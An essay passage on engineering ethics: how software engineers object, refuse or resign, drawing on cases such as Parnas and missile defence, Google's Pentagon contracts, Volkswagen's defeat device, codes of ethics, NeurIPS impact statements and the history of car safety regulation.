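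The Ford memo does better on this test than its reputation suggests. Its table lists the number of deaths and the dollar value assigned to each, so a regulator who thought $200,000 was too low could change the figure and easily recalculate the total. The people who might burn had no say until a magazine published the table. Gioia's office did worse because its members accepted the risk of more fires without anyone having to argue that it was acceptable.

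The team should also be able to name a result that would change its plans. If the video company would release the same app no matter how many children were losing sleep, its measurements have no more effect than the discussion question in the data science assignment.

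## Objecting, refusing and resigning

An engineer whose employer won't act on a concern can keep arguing, refuse the work or resign. Any of these may leave the engineer much worse off without changing the product.

For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, and what happened next. They received 115 survey responses in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They recruited through Twitter, programming forums and a developer meetup, and people without concerns had little reason to reply, so the study can't show how common any concern or outcome is. It is better evidence of how these disputes unfold, though it includes only the engineers' accounts.

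### Four scopes of concern

Widder and colleagues sort concerns by how much of the organisation's plans they call into question. The narrowest concerns are about bugs. For example, one engineer noticed a safety problem in a simulation of construction cranes. Several well-publicised crane accidents had made everyone nervous, so the company investigated and found a data entry error.

The next scope is a feature that someone deliberately requested. The same engineer had to write software that rounded down the coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some owners flood insurance. He had been flooded himself. He suggested adding a third answer besides yes and no, so that someone could check the properties close to a boundary. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he quit.

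He was presumably as persuasive about insurance as about cranes, but the crane company already wanted an accurate simulation, whereas he had to convince the insurance client to want something new.

A third group of concerns covers whole products. A contractor at a marketing firm had to build a model to find people likely to take on unsustainable debt, so that a client could sell them high-interest loans. A more accurate model would only have found them more efficiently. The widest concerns are about the organisation's purpose. An engineer at a payday lender didn't object to his own work, which was preventing fraud, but to payday lending itself. He imagined that if he told the founders to shut down or lose him, they would reply, "Alright, leave, I guess."

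Narrower concerns were easier to resolve, but even a sympathetic manager might reject a small change. One engineer objected to an app that tracked employees on their personal phones, and proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. His manager agreed that the company couldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change as too much work.

Some engineers did better by appealing to something their managers already cared about. One who worried about surveillance persuaded his managers to drop software that identifies the person in a picture and build software that checks whether two pictures show the same person. He pointed out that the team was understaffed and the second project was easier. Another engineer, who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients, refused to work on it and told his manager to write him up or fire him.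 Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. An engineer assigned to get around spam filters deliberately did the job badly.

Resignation had mixed results. One person turned down a contract, saw the company hire somebody else, and later wished they had taken the job and done it poorly. In another case, the client cancelled the project after the engineer left. The contractor from the marketing firm thought leaving had probably doomed a project, because nobody else there could deploy the models. These few cases suggest that a resignation stops a project mainly when the engineer is hard to replace and the project is already shaky.

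Personal circumstances affected who could take the risk. One interviewee could afford to act because of life insurance money from his father's death, while others mentioned children or debts. Another said that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie the right to stay in the United States to a job, often have to take whatever work is available if they lose theirs. Workplace culture also mattered. Engineers found it easier to speak up where executives were approachable and harder where managers were hostile, but a few held back because their boss was friendly. One found it easier to speak up when working remotely because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

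### What developers say they would do

For *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict "certain human freedoms or liberties" in their work, 74% said they would still build the feature and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

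There are reasons to be cautious about the 74% figure. The question's example was a security feature "that could be used to surveil citizens," which describes many ordinary security features. A developer might agree to build a log of who enters an office but refuse to build a tool for following protesters. The question is also hypothetical, while the one described in the paper's methods section asks whether an employer had ever applied such pressure and how the developer responded. The paper doesn't include the questionnaire, which is available on request. One of the answers was "I would do it without significant objection," so some of the 74% may have meant that they would object first and then comply. The sample also wasn't random, and Miklian and Hoelscher call their results exploratory.

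In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) asked 217 software practitioners about their experience. Of those who answered the question, 38% said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Among the 123 who saw ethical issues in their employer's software, 61% felt their opinions on these issues were valued, but about a quarter could rarely or never intervene. Roughly another quarter said that raising an issue with senior colleagues rarely or never influenced the product. These results are more hopeful than those from Widder and colleagues' interviews, perhaps because people with a grievance were more likely to volunteer for the interviews.

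Women in this survey were more likely than men to take concerns to senior colleagues and to feel valued when they did. Black respondents were more likely than white ones to say that their feedback changed the product. But the two largest groups, with about 60 people in each, were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, mostly in Africa, so the survey can't separate the possible effects of gender, race, and how companies in different countries treat their staff.

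### David Parnas and missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon known as Star Wars, and in 1985 appointed a panel on the computers that would run it. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on military software for years, resigned from the panel that June and submitted eight short essays arguing that nobody would ever be able to trust the software. He published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), where he insists that his conclusions are technical and don't come from any objection to weapons.

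Parnas begins with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If an engineer loads a beam slightly more, it bends slightly more, so a few tests show how it will behave under the loads in between. But a slightly different input can send a program down a path nobody has examined, and a large program has too many possible states to check them all. Software becomes reliable only when people use it in realistic conditions and fix what fails. Parnas mentions programmers the military flew to ships by helicopter to make such fixes.

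Nobody could test missile-defence software realistically before a nuclear attack. In that attack, the enemy might use decoys that the programmers had never seen and destroy part of the computer network. The battle would also be over before anyone could fix a bug.

The rest of the panel disagreed. In its *Summer Study 1985*, the Eastport Study Group (1985) concluded that the software could be built with technology that could exist within several years. It agreed with Parnas that there are "inflexible limits" on how complex and reliable software can be, but thought a different design could get around them. If the weapons depended less on central coordination, engineers could test small parts of the system and estimate how the whole would perform. This helps, although a mistake in a shared design can affect every part that uses it.

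The panel also thought the first versions of the system would only need to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed. Parnas was asking whether anyone could rely on the system so completely that nuclear weapons would no longer matter, which was Reagan's goal. His point about testing is very strong against that goal but weaker against the panel's.

Parnas had less to lose than most engineers who resign, since he was a professor and the panel was part-time work at $1,000 a day. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) recalled that he had still expected to lose all his military contracts, but had not. He said that scientists who knew the president's system wasn't real had told him "it is good for my laboratory." The programme continued without him. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, but cost and the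 end of the Cold War are at least as likely to be the reason as his resignation.

Parnas's technical argument gave Congress and the public something to examine, which a statement of conscience might not have done. But it couldn't settle whether an engineer should help build a missile defence that would work. By 1987 Parnas had decided for himself, and wanted no more contracts with the US military because he didn't consider it a force for security.

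### Google and the Pentagon

In 2018, Google employees successfully opposed the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract, and it then published AI principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

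The employees' protest ended Google's part in Project Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. The protest also led Google to pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Google deleted that pledge from its AI principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks. It signed hours after more than 600 employees had publicly asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The contract permits "any lawful government purpose." Under its terms, the models shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to a summary of the BBC's coverage by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). But Fortune (2026) quoted Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google's AI laboratory,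 DeepMind, as saying that Google can't veto what the Pentagon does.

By then executives had seen how the Pentagon could respond to a refusal. After Anthropic rejected similar terms, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk." The Next Web reported in October that a federal appeals court had upheld that designation in September 2026 and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

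Turner spent two months trying to prevent the deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a plan that depended on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who was one of the company's earliest employees and helped lead work on its Gemini models. In 2018, Dean had pledged not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to fight, and Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner explained in Transformer, a publication about AI, that he hoped to persuade Dean over lunch to threaten to leave if Google signed an unethical deal. Google signed anyway, and Turner resigned.

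Dean left Google in August 2026. Turner welcomed his departure but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon contract. There is no sign that Dean made the threat, so the episode doesn't settle whether he could have stopped the deal.

Turner wasn't the only one to leave. A Google director who resigned in June said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026). In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori, who had joined to make electrical grids more efficient, quit over Google's military work for the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who have left AI companies for fear that AI might someday turn against humanity. Google responded that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and has policies against retaliation. None of these departures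 is known to have changed the contract.

The 2026 letter had far fewer signatures than the one in 2018, and in 2024 Google had dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over its cloud contract with Israel. Its main competitors had accepted similar Pentagon terms. Above all, military work had become more important to the company. Google gave up one fairly small contract when it dropped Maven, but it might have lost its standing with the government if it had refused in 2026. In Widder and colleagues' terms, the concern was now about the company's purpose rather than one product.

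### A narrower demand at OpenAI

Staff at OpenAI won a smaller change, to the company's exit agreements. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that the company had been making departing employees promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had refused to sign. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from it.

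The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, asking companies to stop punishing criticism and to let staff report risks anonymously. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, had resigned in May, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI could give up the clause with little effect on its work, but meeting Leike's complaint would have meant moving people and computing power away from products.

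### How much power scarce engineers have

The Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech* argues that there are strong reasons to believe firms must heed tech workers' values, because these workers are highly skilled. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI, although the dispute there wasn't about the ethics of a product. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees were nearly unanimous, had another employer ready to hire them, and wanted Altman back, as the company's investors did. They also stood to make money from a share sale that his dismissal had put at risk.

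Ethical protests rarely have all these advantages. Widder and colleagues note that Palantir's chief executive lost some of his "favorite employees" over a contract with US immigration authorities, and the contract continued. Companies will spend heavily on scarce researchers, but they usually offer money rather than ethical concessions. In 2024 Google reportedly spent $2.7 billion on a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher, but he was leaving again by June 2026, according to *Fortune*. Several other senior researchers left with Dean that August, as Nolan (2026) reported in a *Fortune* article on stalled models and burnout at DeepMind. A company that already loses people for commercial reasons may find it hard to tell how many it would keep by turning down a contract.

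The job market has also made refusing riskier for some engineers than for others. In 2022 an interviewee told Widder and colleagues that every developer he knew had kept working through the 2008 crash, so developers had a duty to be difficult about ethics: "This work doesn't get done without us." Developers starting out now have less job security. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to show that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. A leading AI researcher who resigns can probably get new offers within days, but a junior developer who refuses an assignment may be out of work for months.

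Scarcity therefore makes it safer to object, but doesn't guarantee that the objection will succeed. An engineer's threat to leave works only if losing that person would hurt the company more than giving in. That was probably true of the hospital update, but it's hard to believe it was true of the Pentagon contract, unless people like Dean had threatened to leave together.

### The Volkswagen engineers

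Engineers at Volkswagen had a different kind of power because they knew about a crime. In 2006 they found that a new diesel engine for the American market couldn't meet the limit on nitrogen oxides without sacrificing qualities that customers wanted. They wrote software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

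Some of the Volkswagen engineers objected. When it pleaded guilty in 2017, the company admitted that at a meeting in November 2006 a supervisor heard how the defeat device worked, decided to go ahead, and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. When parts of the exhaust system began to fail in 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, so they made the software better at distinguishing emissions tests from normal driving.

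The engineers objected to one feature, but Volkswagen couldn't legally sell the car in the United States as designed without it, so they were in effect questioning the whole product. Any of them could have ended the scheme by telling a regulator. It lasted until outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road in 2014 and regulators pressed the company for an explanation. In August 2015 an employee told Californian officials about the software, against his supervisors' instructions. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop it, received a 40-month prison sentence in 2017.

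### Whistleblower protection

Some engineers who report dangers at AI companies now have legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The act covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, and the danger must be catastrophic, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 proposed broader protection nationwide.

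The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and staff can report anonymously to the Commission's AI Office. British law, which applies to DeepMind's London staff, overrides contract terms that would stop workers making protected reports of crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety. It sets stricter conditions for reports to the press.

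These laws would help an engineer in a case like Volkswagen's more than one in Liguori's position. Liguori objected to a contract that Google had announced and that nobody has shown to be illegal, so she had no hidden violation to report. She told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise Google, but that she didn't consider stating facts to be criticism.

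## Codes of ethics, impact statements and ethics staff

An engineer who objects alone risks a lot and often changes nothing. Professional societies, research conferences and companies have tried to make ethical questions a regular part of the work through codes of ethics, required statements about the effects of research, and staff whose job is to raise problems. These measures have spread widely, but few researchers have tested whether they change what engineers build.

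### The ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The ACM intends the code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it has that effect.

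The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, each briefly describing a dilemma, and chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Many of the vignettes were based on questions programmers had posted to an online forum.

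The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, among either students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen case and asked about writing software to evade a test:

| | Would write it | Chose the other action | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the code | 5 | 23 | 1 |
| Students without it | 7 | 24 | 3 |
| Professionals with the code | 21 | 27 | 1 |
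| Professionals without it | 21 | 32 | 3 |

Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write the software, although 100 thought ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

The null result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The comparison group also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only large differences, of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points. On one vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 50% of those without it, but the gap wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Participants also only stated what they would do, and at work they would have had more than two options.

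McNamara and colleagues' experiment suggests that showing developers a code just before they decide won't change most of their answers. In earlier experiments in other fields, several found that codes reduced unethical choices and others found no effect. A code might still help in ways that a single questionnaire can't measure, such as giving an engineer something to cite when refusing an order.

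Knowing about a real scandal was more clearly linked to people's choices. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, and none of them would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, so the story may not have changed their minds. Still, the result is consistent with the trial of "sticky stories," in which practitioners thought about a problem for longer after vivid accounts of harm than after plain ones.

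### Licensing

State boards can fine licensed engineers, or take away their licences, for working beyond their competence. In the late 1990s the Texas board asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define exams for software engineers. The ACM's council declared in May 1999 that licensing was premature and wouldn't solve the problem of unreliable software. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from a committee the two societies ran together because it thought the committee had become too closely associated with licensing, according to the ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM.

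Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, helped lead an ACM task force on licensing people who write safety-critical software. The task force explained its objections in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). Every candidate for a licence had to pass an eight-hour exam on engineering fundamentals, including fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers had studied or needed. The exams were multiple choice, and the task force doubted that this format could measure skill in building safety-critical software. A licensing law would also not have covered almost anyone who wrote such software, because industry was exempt.

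The task force also worried about lawsuits. American courts had rejected malpractice claims against software engineers because their profession wasn't licensed. Licensing would have opened engineers to such claims, and insurance against them cost as much as $50,000 a year in some professions. The task force feared that juries and insurers would end up deciding what counted as good engineering. That is a serious concern, but it is also serious if someone injured by careless work can't sue the person who did it.

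The task force published its reasons for rejecting licensing and suggested alternatives, such as government regulation and independent inspection of software. Its strongest argument was the exemption, though that is as much a reason to end the exemption as to give up on licensing.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), two IEEE organisations and the Texas board went ahead and developed a licensing exam for software engineers. NCEES, the national council that runs the exams, first offered it in 2013. The first five sittings had 81 candidates in total. NSPE (2018) counted 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES discontinued the exam after April 2019.

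NCEES's director of exam services told NSPE that it was hard to get people to take an exam for a profession that the state boards didn't regulate. IEEE-USA InSight also blamed the fundamentals exam, much as the ACM's task force had. The fact that few people took the exam is little evidence about whether a compulsory licence would make software safer, since hardly anyone needed this licence in order to work.

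### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Conferences have more power over machine learning researchers than professional societies do, because they decide which papers to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible benefits and harms to society. Reviewers could also refer a paper to a team of ethics experts.

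*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the conference allowed for work that was very theoretical or had no foreseeable application. A quarter of the theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of the papers on applications. The shortest statements read "Not applicable." The longest, at 4,337 words, was for OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3.

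Authors tended to discuss benefits more than harms. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative," and 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation." These counts are crude, because a sentence denying any negative impact still adds to the negative total. But authors had an incentive to play down the harms of work they were trying to publish. Some nevertheless examined the ethics of their work thoroughly. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) found that researchers discussed privacy, jobs and the environment, and recommended ways to reduce harm.

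The requirement lasted one year. The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 surveyed authors, concluded that they wanted more guidance and more flexibility, and replaced the statement with a checklist. The checklist included a question about whether the authors had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. That year NeurIPS accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026).

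NeurIPS (2026) still requires authors to complete its checklist. It doesn't require a section on broader impacts, but it tells authors to consider possible harms and can revoke the publication of a paper that violates its code of ethics. In the version of the checklist reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on an unrelated subject, authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and add a sentence or two of explanation. The conference rejects any paper that leaves the checklist out. Unlike the checklist, a discussion of harms in the main text counts towards the page limit, so it leaves less room for the results.

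*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that such checklists lead researchers to think of ethics statements as bureaucracy. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), which examined 3,124 checklists from a 2025 conference on language processing, gives this some support. Authors complied more with the questions about reproducing their results than with those about ethics and society, and most dismissed the risks of their work. Some may have been right to, because a paper on grammar may pose hardly any risk, whereas nearly every paper has a method to describe.

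It is unclear whether these measures have changed what people research. An author can write a thoughtful impact statement after the work is finished. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* notes that earlier studies had not examined whether ethics reviews shape research.

### Ethics staff in companies

Many technology companies employ people to find ethical problems in their AI products. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 of them specialists in responsible AI. They had approached more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

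Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff but didn't have to follow their recommendations. Product managers controlled the schedule and resources, so the ethics staff had to persuade them. One man, whom the researchers call Dave, found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure the right people attended when he presented his results. Another staff member, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Others built automated tools that took little effort to use, or tried to join projects at the design stage, when a project could still change without missing a deadline, but teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training the model.

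Kate's approach works when fixing the ethical problem also improves the product, as with a voice assistant that misunderstands some accents. It is less useful when the harm is profitable. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving its platform unchanged than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. Several interviewees also described problems that a team could solve only by not using AI for the feature, which is hard to present as a product improvement.

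Company targets also caused trouble. When one ethics worker recommended software that compares how well a model works for different groups, engineers asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the staff relied on, and James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Dave eventually left one company because he expected to find a serious problem around the time of a launch and would have had no protection if he reported it.

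Some managers saw no reason to involve the ethics staff. A director at one large company had never consulted its fairness team and said that fairness issues "rarely surface," although academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

The interviews are good evidence of how ethics staff try to persuade people, but not of how often they succeed. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor could be in that 80% because of a single unimplemented recommendation, so the figure doesn't mean that companies ignore most of the advice they get.

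### A review of 161 studies

Studies of responsible AI in companies have multiplied since 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 of them, published up to August 2025. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In more recent studies, practitioners generally know about these concerns and can explain why they matter, even if dealing with them isn't part of their job.

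The best evidence that people changed their minds comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Most other comparisons involve different people at different times, and practitioners may also have learned what interviewers hope to hear.

Practitioners reported that their practices had changed as well. Many participants in the early studies had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had were often responding to a public incident or to one determined colleague, and some discovered biases by chance. One study found organisations telling staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. From about 2023, many practitioners described established procedures, and in one study fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers.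 Practitioners also began using free software for measuring fairness, which few had known about earlier, and some companies now count good documentation towards performance targets.

More than 120 of the studies report that practitioners lack expertise or training, and more than 120 that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Over 100 describe tools and guidelines too abstract to apply to a real product. Start-ups find it harder than large companies to spare time or staff for responsible AI.

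A team without training can also do the work badly while appearing thorough. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to try to justify the model. Because common measures conflict, as they did in the COMPAS dispute, someone who tries enough of them will probably find one that the model passes. Participants in another study tried to prevent discrimination by removing sex from the data, but a model can often infer sex from other details.

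European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI, and often said they had learned about it through the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In the United States and Britain, people more often learned about it from company policies and public debate. Privacy, which is heavily regulated, ranked first in all four studies that compared practitioners' priorities.

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) questioned 414 people in 43 countries for a separate survey, *Ethics Practices in AI Development*. The best predictor of whether people knew ethical principles for AI was whether they knew about government initiatives on AI, especially the EU's AI Act. People interested in ethics may read about both, so the survey can't show that the law raised awareness. Culture may matter too, since German practitioners mentioned their country's tradition of works councils, and Norwegians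 its tradition of involving users in design. But data protection law is the most plausible reason that privacy comes first. Deng and colleagues also found that companies often wrote policies and created jobs because they expected regulation, before anyone enforced it.

Nearly all of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Microsoft sells AI products and developed one of the fairness toolkits, so the reviewers may be inclined to see progress, though they are frank about the failures. The review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another.

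Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning that predict outcomes, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, and they want researchers to study companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### The charge of "ethics washing"

Critics accuse technology companies of "ethics washing," or advertising a commitment to ethics that doesn't change their priorities or practices. Ali and colleagues think this criticism is too simple, and distinguish two ways a policy can fail. A company may have a policy that nobody follows, or its staff may follow the policy without achieving its purpose.

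Deng and colleagues found some evidence of policies that nobody follows, which come closest to ethics washing. Two of the studies describe organisations adopting fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. Others found that firms in finance, healthcare and human resources often required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. But the procedures that practitioners have described since 2023 are hard to dismiss as advertising, because few people outside the companies ever see them.

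Staff can also follow a policy faithfully without making anyone better off. After the United States outlawed discrimination at work, employers set up personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence, even where the treatment of workers hadn't changed. Deng and colleagues think something similar may already be happening with responsible AI, and it could happen even if everyone involved were sincere.

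*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people involved with AI systems for fighting human trafficking, including police officers, researchers and members of civil society groups. Many people in this field have no commercial reason to pretend to care about ethics. The interviewees often had genuine ethical commitments, but the systems reflected only some of their concerns, while others were narrowed or put off. A gap between principles and practice therefore isn't proof of ethics washing. People working towards a prosecution tend to look for evidence, while people supporting survivors tend to look for threats to the survivors' safety, so they may notice different harms in the same system.

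Many companies do some ethics work, so the charge is wrong about them if it means that they do nothing. There is much better support for a narrower charge, that companies do ethics work only until it delays a launch or costs them money. Many of the studies in the review describe managers resisting in those circumstances, as did several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees. Having a sincere ethics team doesn't refute this charge, because the team doesn't set the launch date. Companies could answer it by publishing which launches they had delayed or cancelled on ethical grounds, and how much that cost. An AI company that drops a feature before release seldom has to tell anyone, whereas car recalls leave a public record.

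## How car safety and software security became routine work

American carmakers treated crash injuries as the driver's problem for decades before 1966, when Congress passed the law that put car recalls on the public record. In the 1990s many software companies treated security flaws in a similar way, and some were openly hostile to people who reported them. Engineers in both industries now work on safety and security routinely, with staff and budgets for it.

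### The 1956 Ford

Crashworthiness is how well a vehicle protects the people in it during a crash. Much of the early research on it came from aviation. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for NHTSA, describes the work of Hugh DeHaven, who wanted to know why people sometimes survived falls from great heights. He set up a programme at Cornell University to study injuries in plane crashes, and later extended it to cars. For 60 days, highway patrolmen and doctors in parts of three states recorded the damage to every wrecked car and the injuries to the people in it. The records showed that being thrown from the car more than doubled the risk of a significant injury, although many motorists believed it would save them.

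The Air Force studied car crashes because they put more of its people in hospital than anything else did. To test how much force the human body could withstand, it strapped volunteers into rocket sleds and stopped the sleds suddenly. In 1954 the American Medical Association asked carmakers to consider fitting seat belts in all cars, and by the end of 1955 one of its delegates was calling for federal safety standards.

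Alex Haynes, a Ford safety engineer who had come from aviation, began research on crash injuries in 1951. Ford later compared 81 cars with seat belts to 81 similar cars without them, in similar accidents, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60%. General Motors refused even to help fund the Cornell study. GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired an industry committee that concluded in 1955 that recommending belts "would be unethical" until engineers knew whether belts caused injuries. Gandelot had been impressed by an experiment in which researchers belted drugged dogs into a cage, using window washers' belts strapped across the dogs' stomachs, and dropped the cage.

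It was reasonable to ask whether seat belts could injure people, but a published Cornell study of 1,039 survivors of light plane crashes had already answered much of that question. The committee's report was never published because Ford and Chrysler refused to accept it, so outsiders couldn't check its reasoning as they could with a rejection that had stated reasons.

Ford's 1956 models had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way gradually and a mirror less likely to scatter glass. Seat belts and a padded dashboard were optional. The company spent a third of its advertising budget on safety, but dropped the theme within months as Chevrolet pulled ahead. Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to the museum The Henry Ford in *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

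The sales figures don't support that conclusion. Ford's car sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but industry sales fell by 26.6%, and Chevrolet had restyled its cars while Ford had barely changed its own. Belt buckle manufacturers, which had mainly served the aircraft market, had been supplying 50 a month, and Ford suddenly needed 1,000 a day. Ronan gives the share of buyers who ordered belts as one in seven in one place and 11.2% in another. Either figure is high for a new option, but more than 85% of buyers didn't want belts enough to pay for them.

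Ronan thinks Ford's retreat delayed car safety by ten years and caused 200,000 deaths. That death toll is almost certainly far too high, because preventing that many deaths would have required everyone to have belts and wear them. In the early 1980s, when nearly every American car had belts, only about 14% of people used them. Most drivers began to wear them only after states required it, starting with New York in 1984.

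### Nader and the 1966 law

In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, the young lawyer Ralph Nader argued that carmakers knew how to make crashes less deadly and chose not to. In the first chapter, he blamed the Chevrolet Corvair's rear suspension for drivers losing control. A government study in 1972 found that the Corvair handled no worse than some other cars of its time. But crash research supported him on the subjects of the rest of the book, which were steering columns, dashboards and doors.

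General Motors hired private detectives to look for something that would discredit Nader. They followed him and questioned his acquaintances. When this came out, the company's president, James Roche, had to apologise at a televised Senate hearing in March 1966. The company later paid Nader $425,000 to settle an invasion-of-privacy lawsuit. The episode put car safety on the front pages, and Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that summer without a dissenting vote.

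The act required the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles. The first standards took effect in January 1968 and covered seat belts, brakes and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Carmakers also had to notify owners of safety defects, but they didn't have to repair the defects for free until Congress amended the law in 1974.

Under the act, Chevrolet had to meet the same steering column standard as Ford, so Ford no longer had to worry that spending money on columns would put it at a disadvantage. An engineer who wanted a safer column could now cite a legal requirement, a test and a deadline, whereas Haynes had needed to persuade executives that customers would pay for it.

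### Airbags and crash ratings

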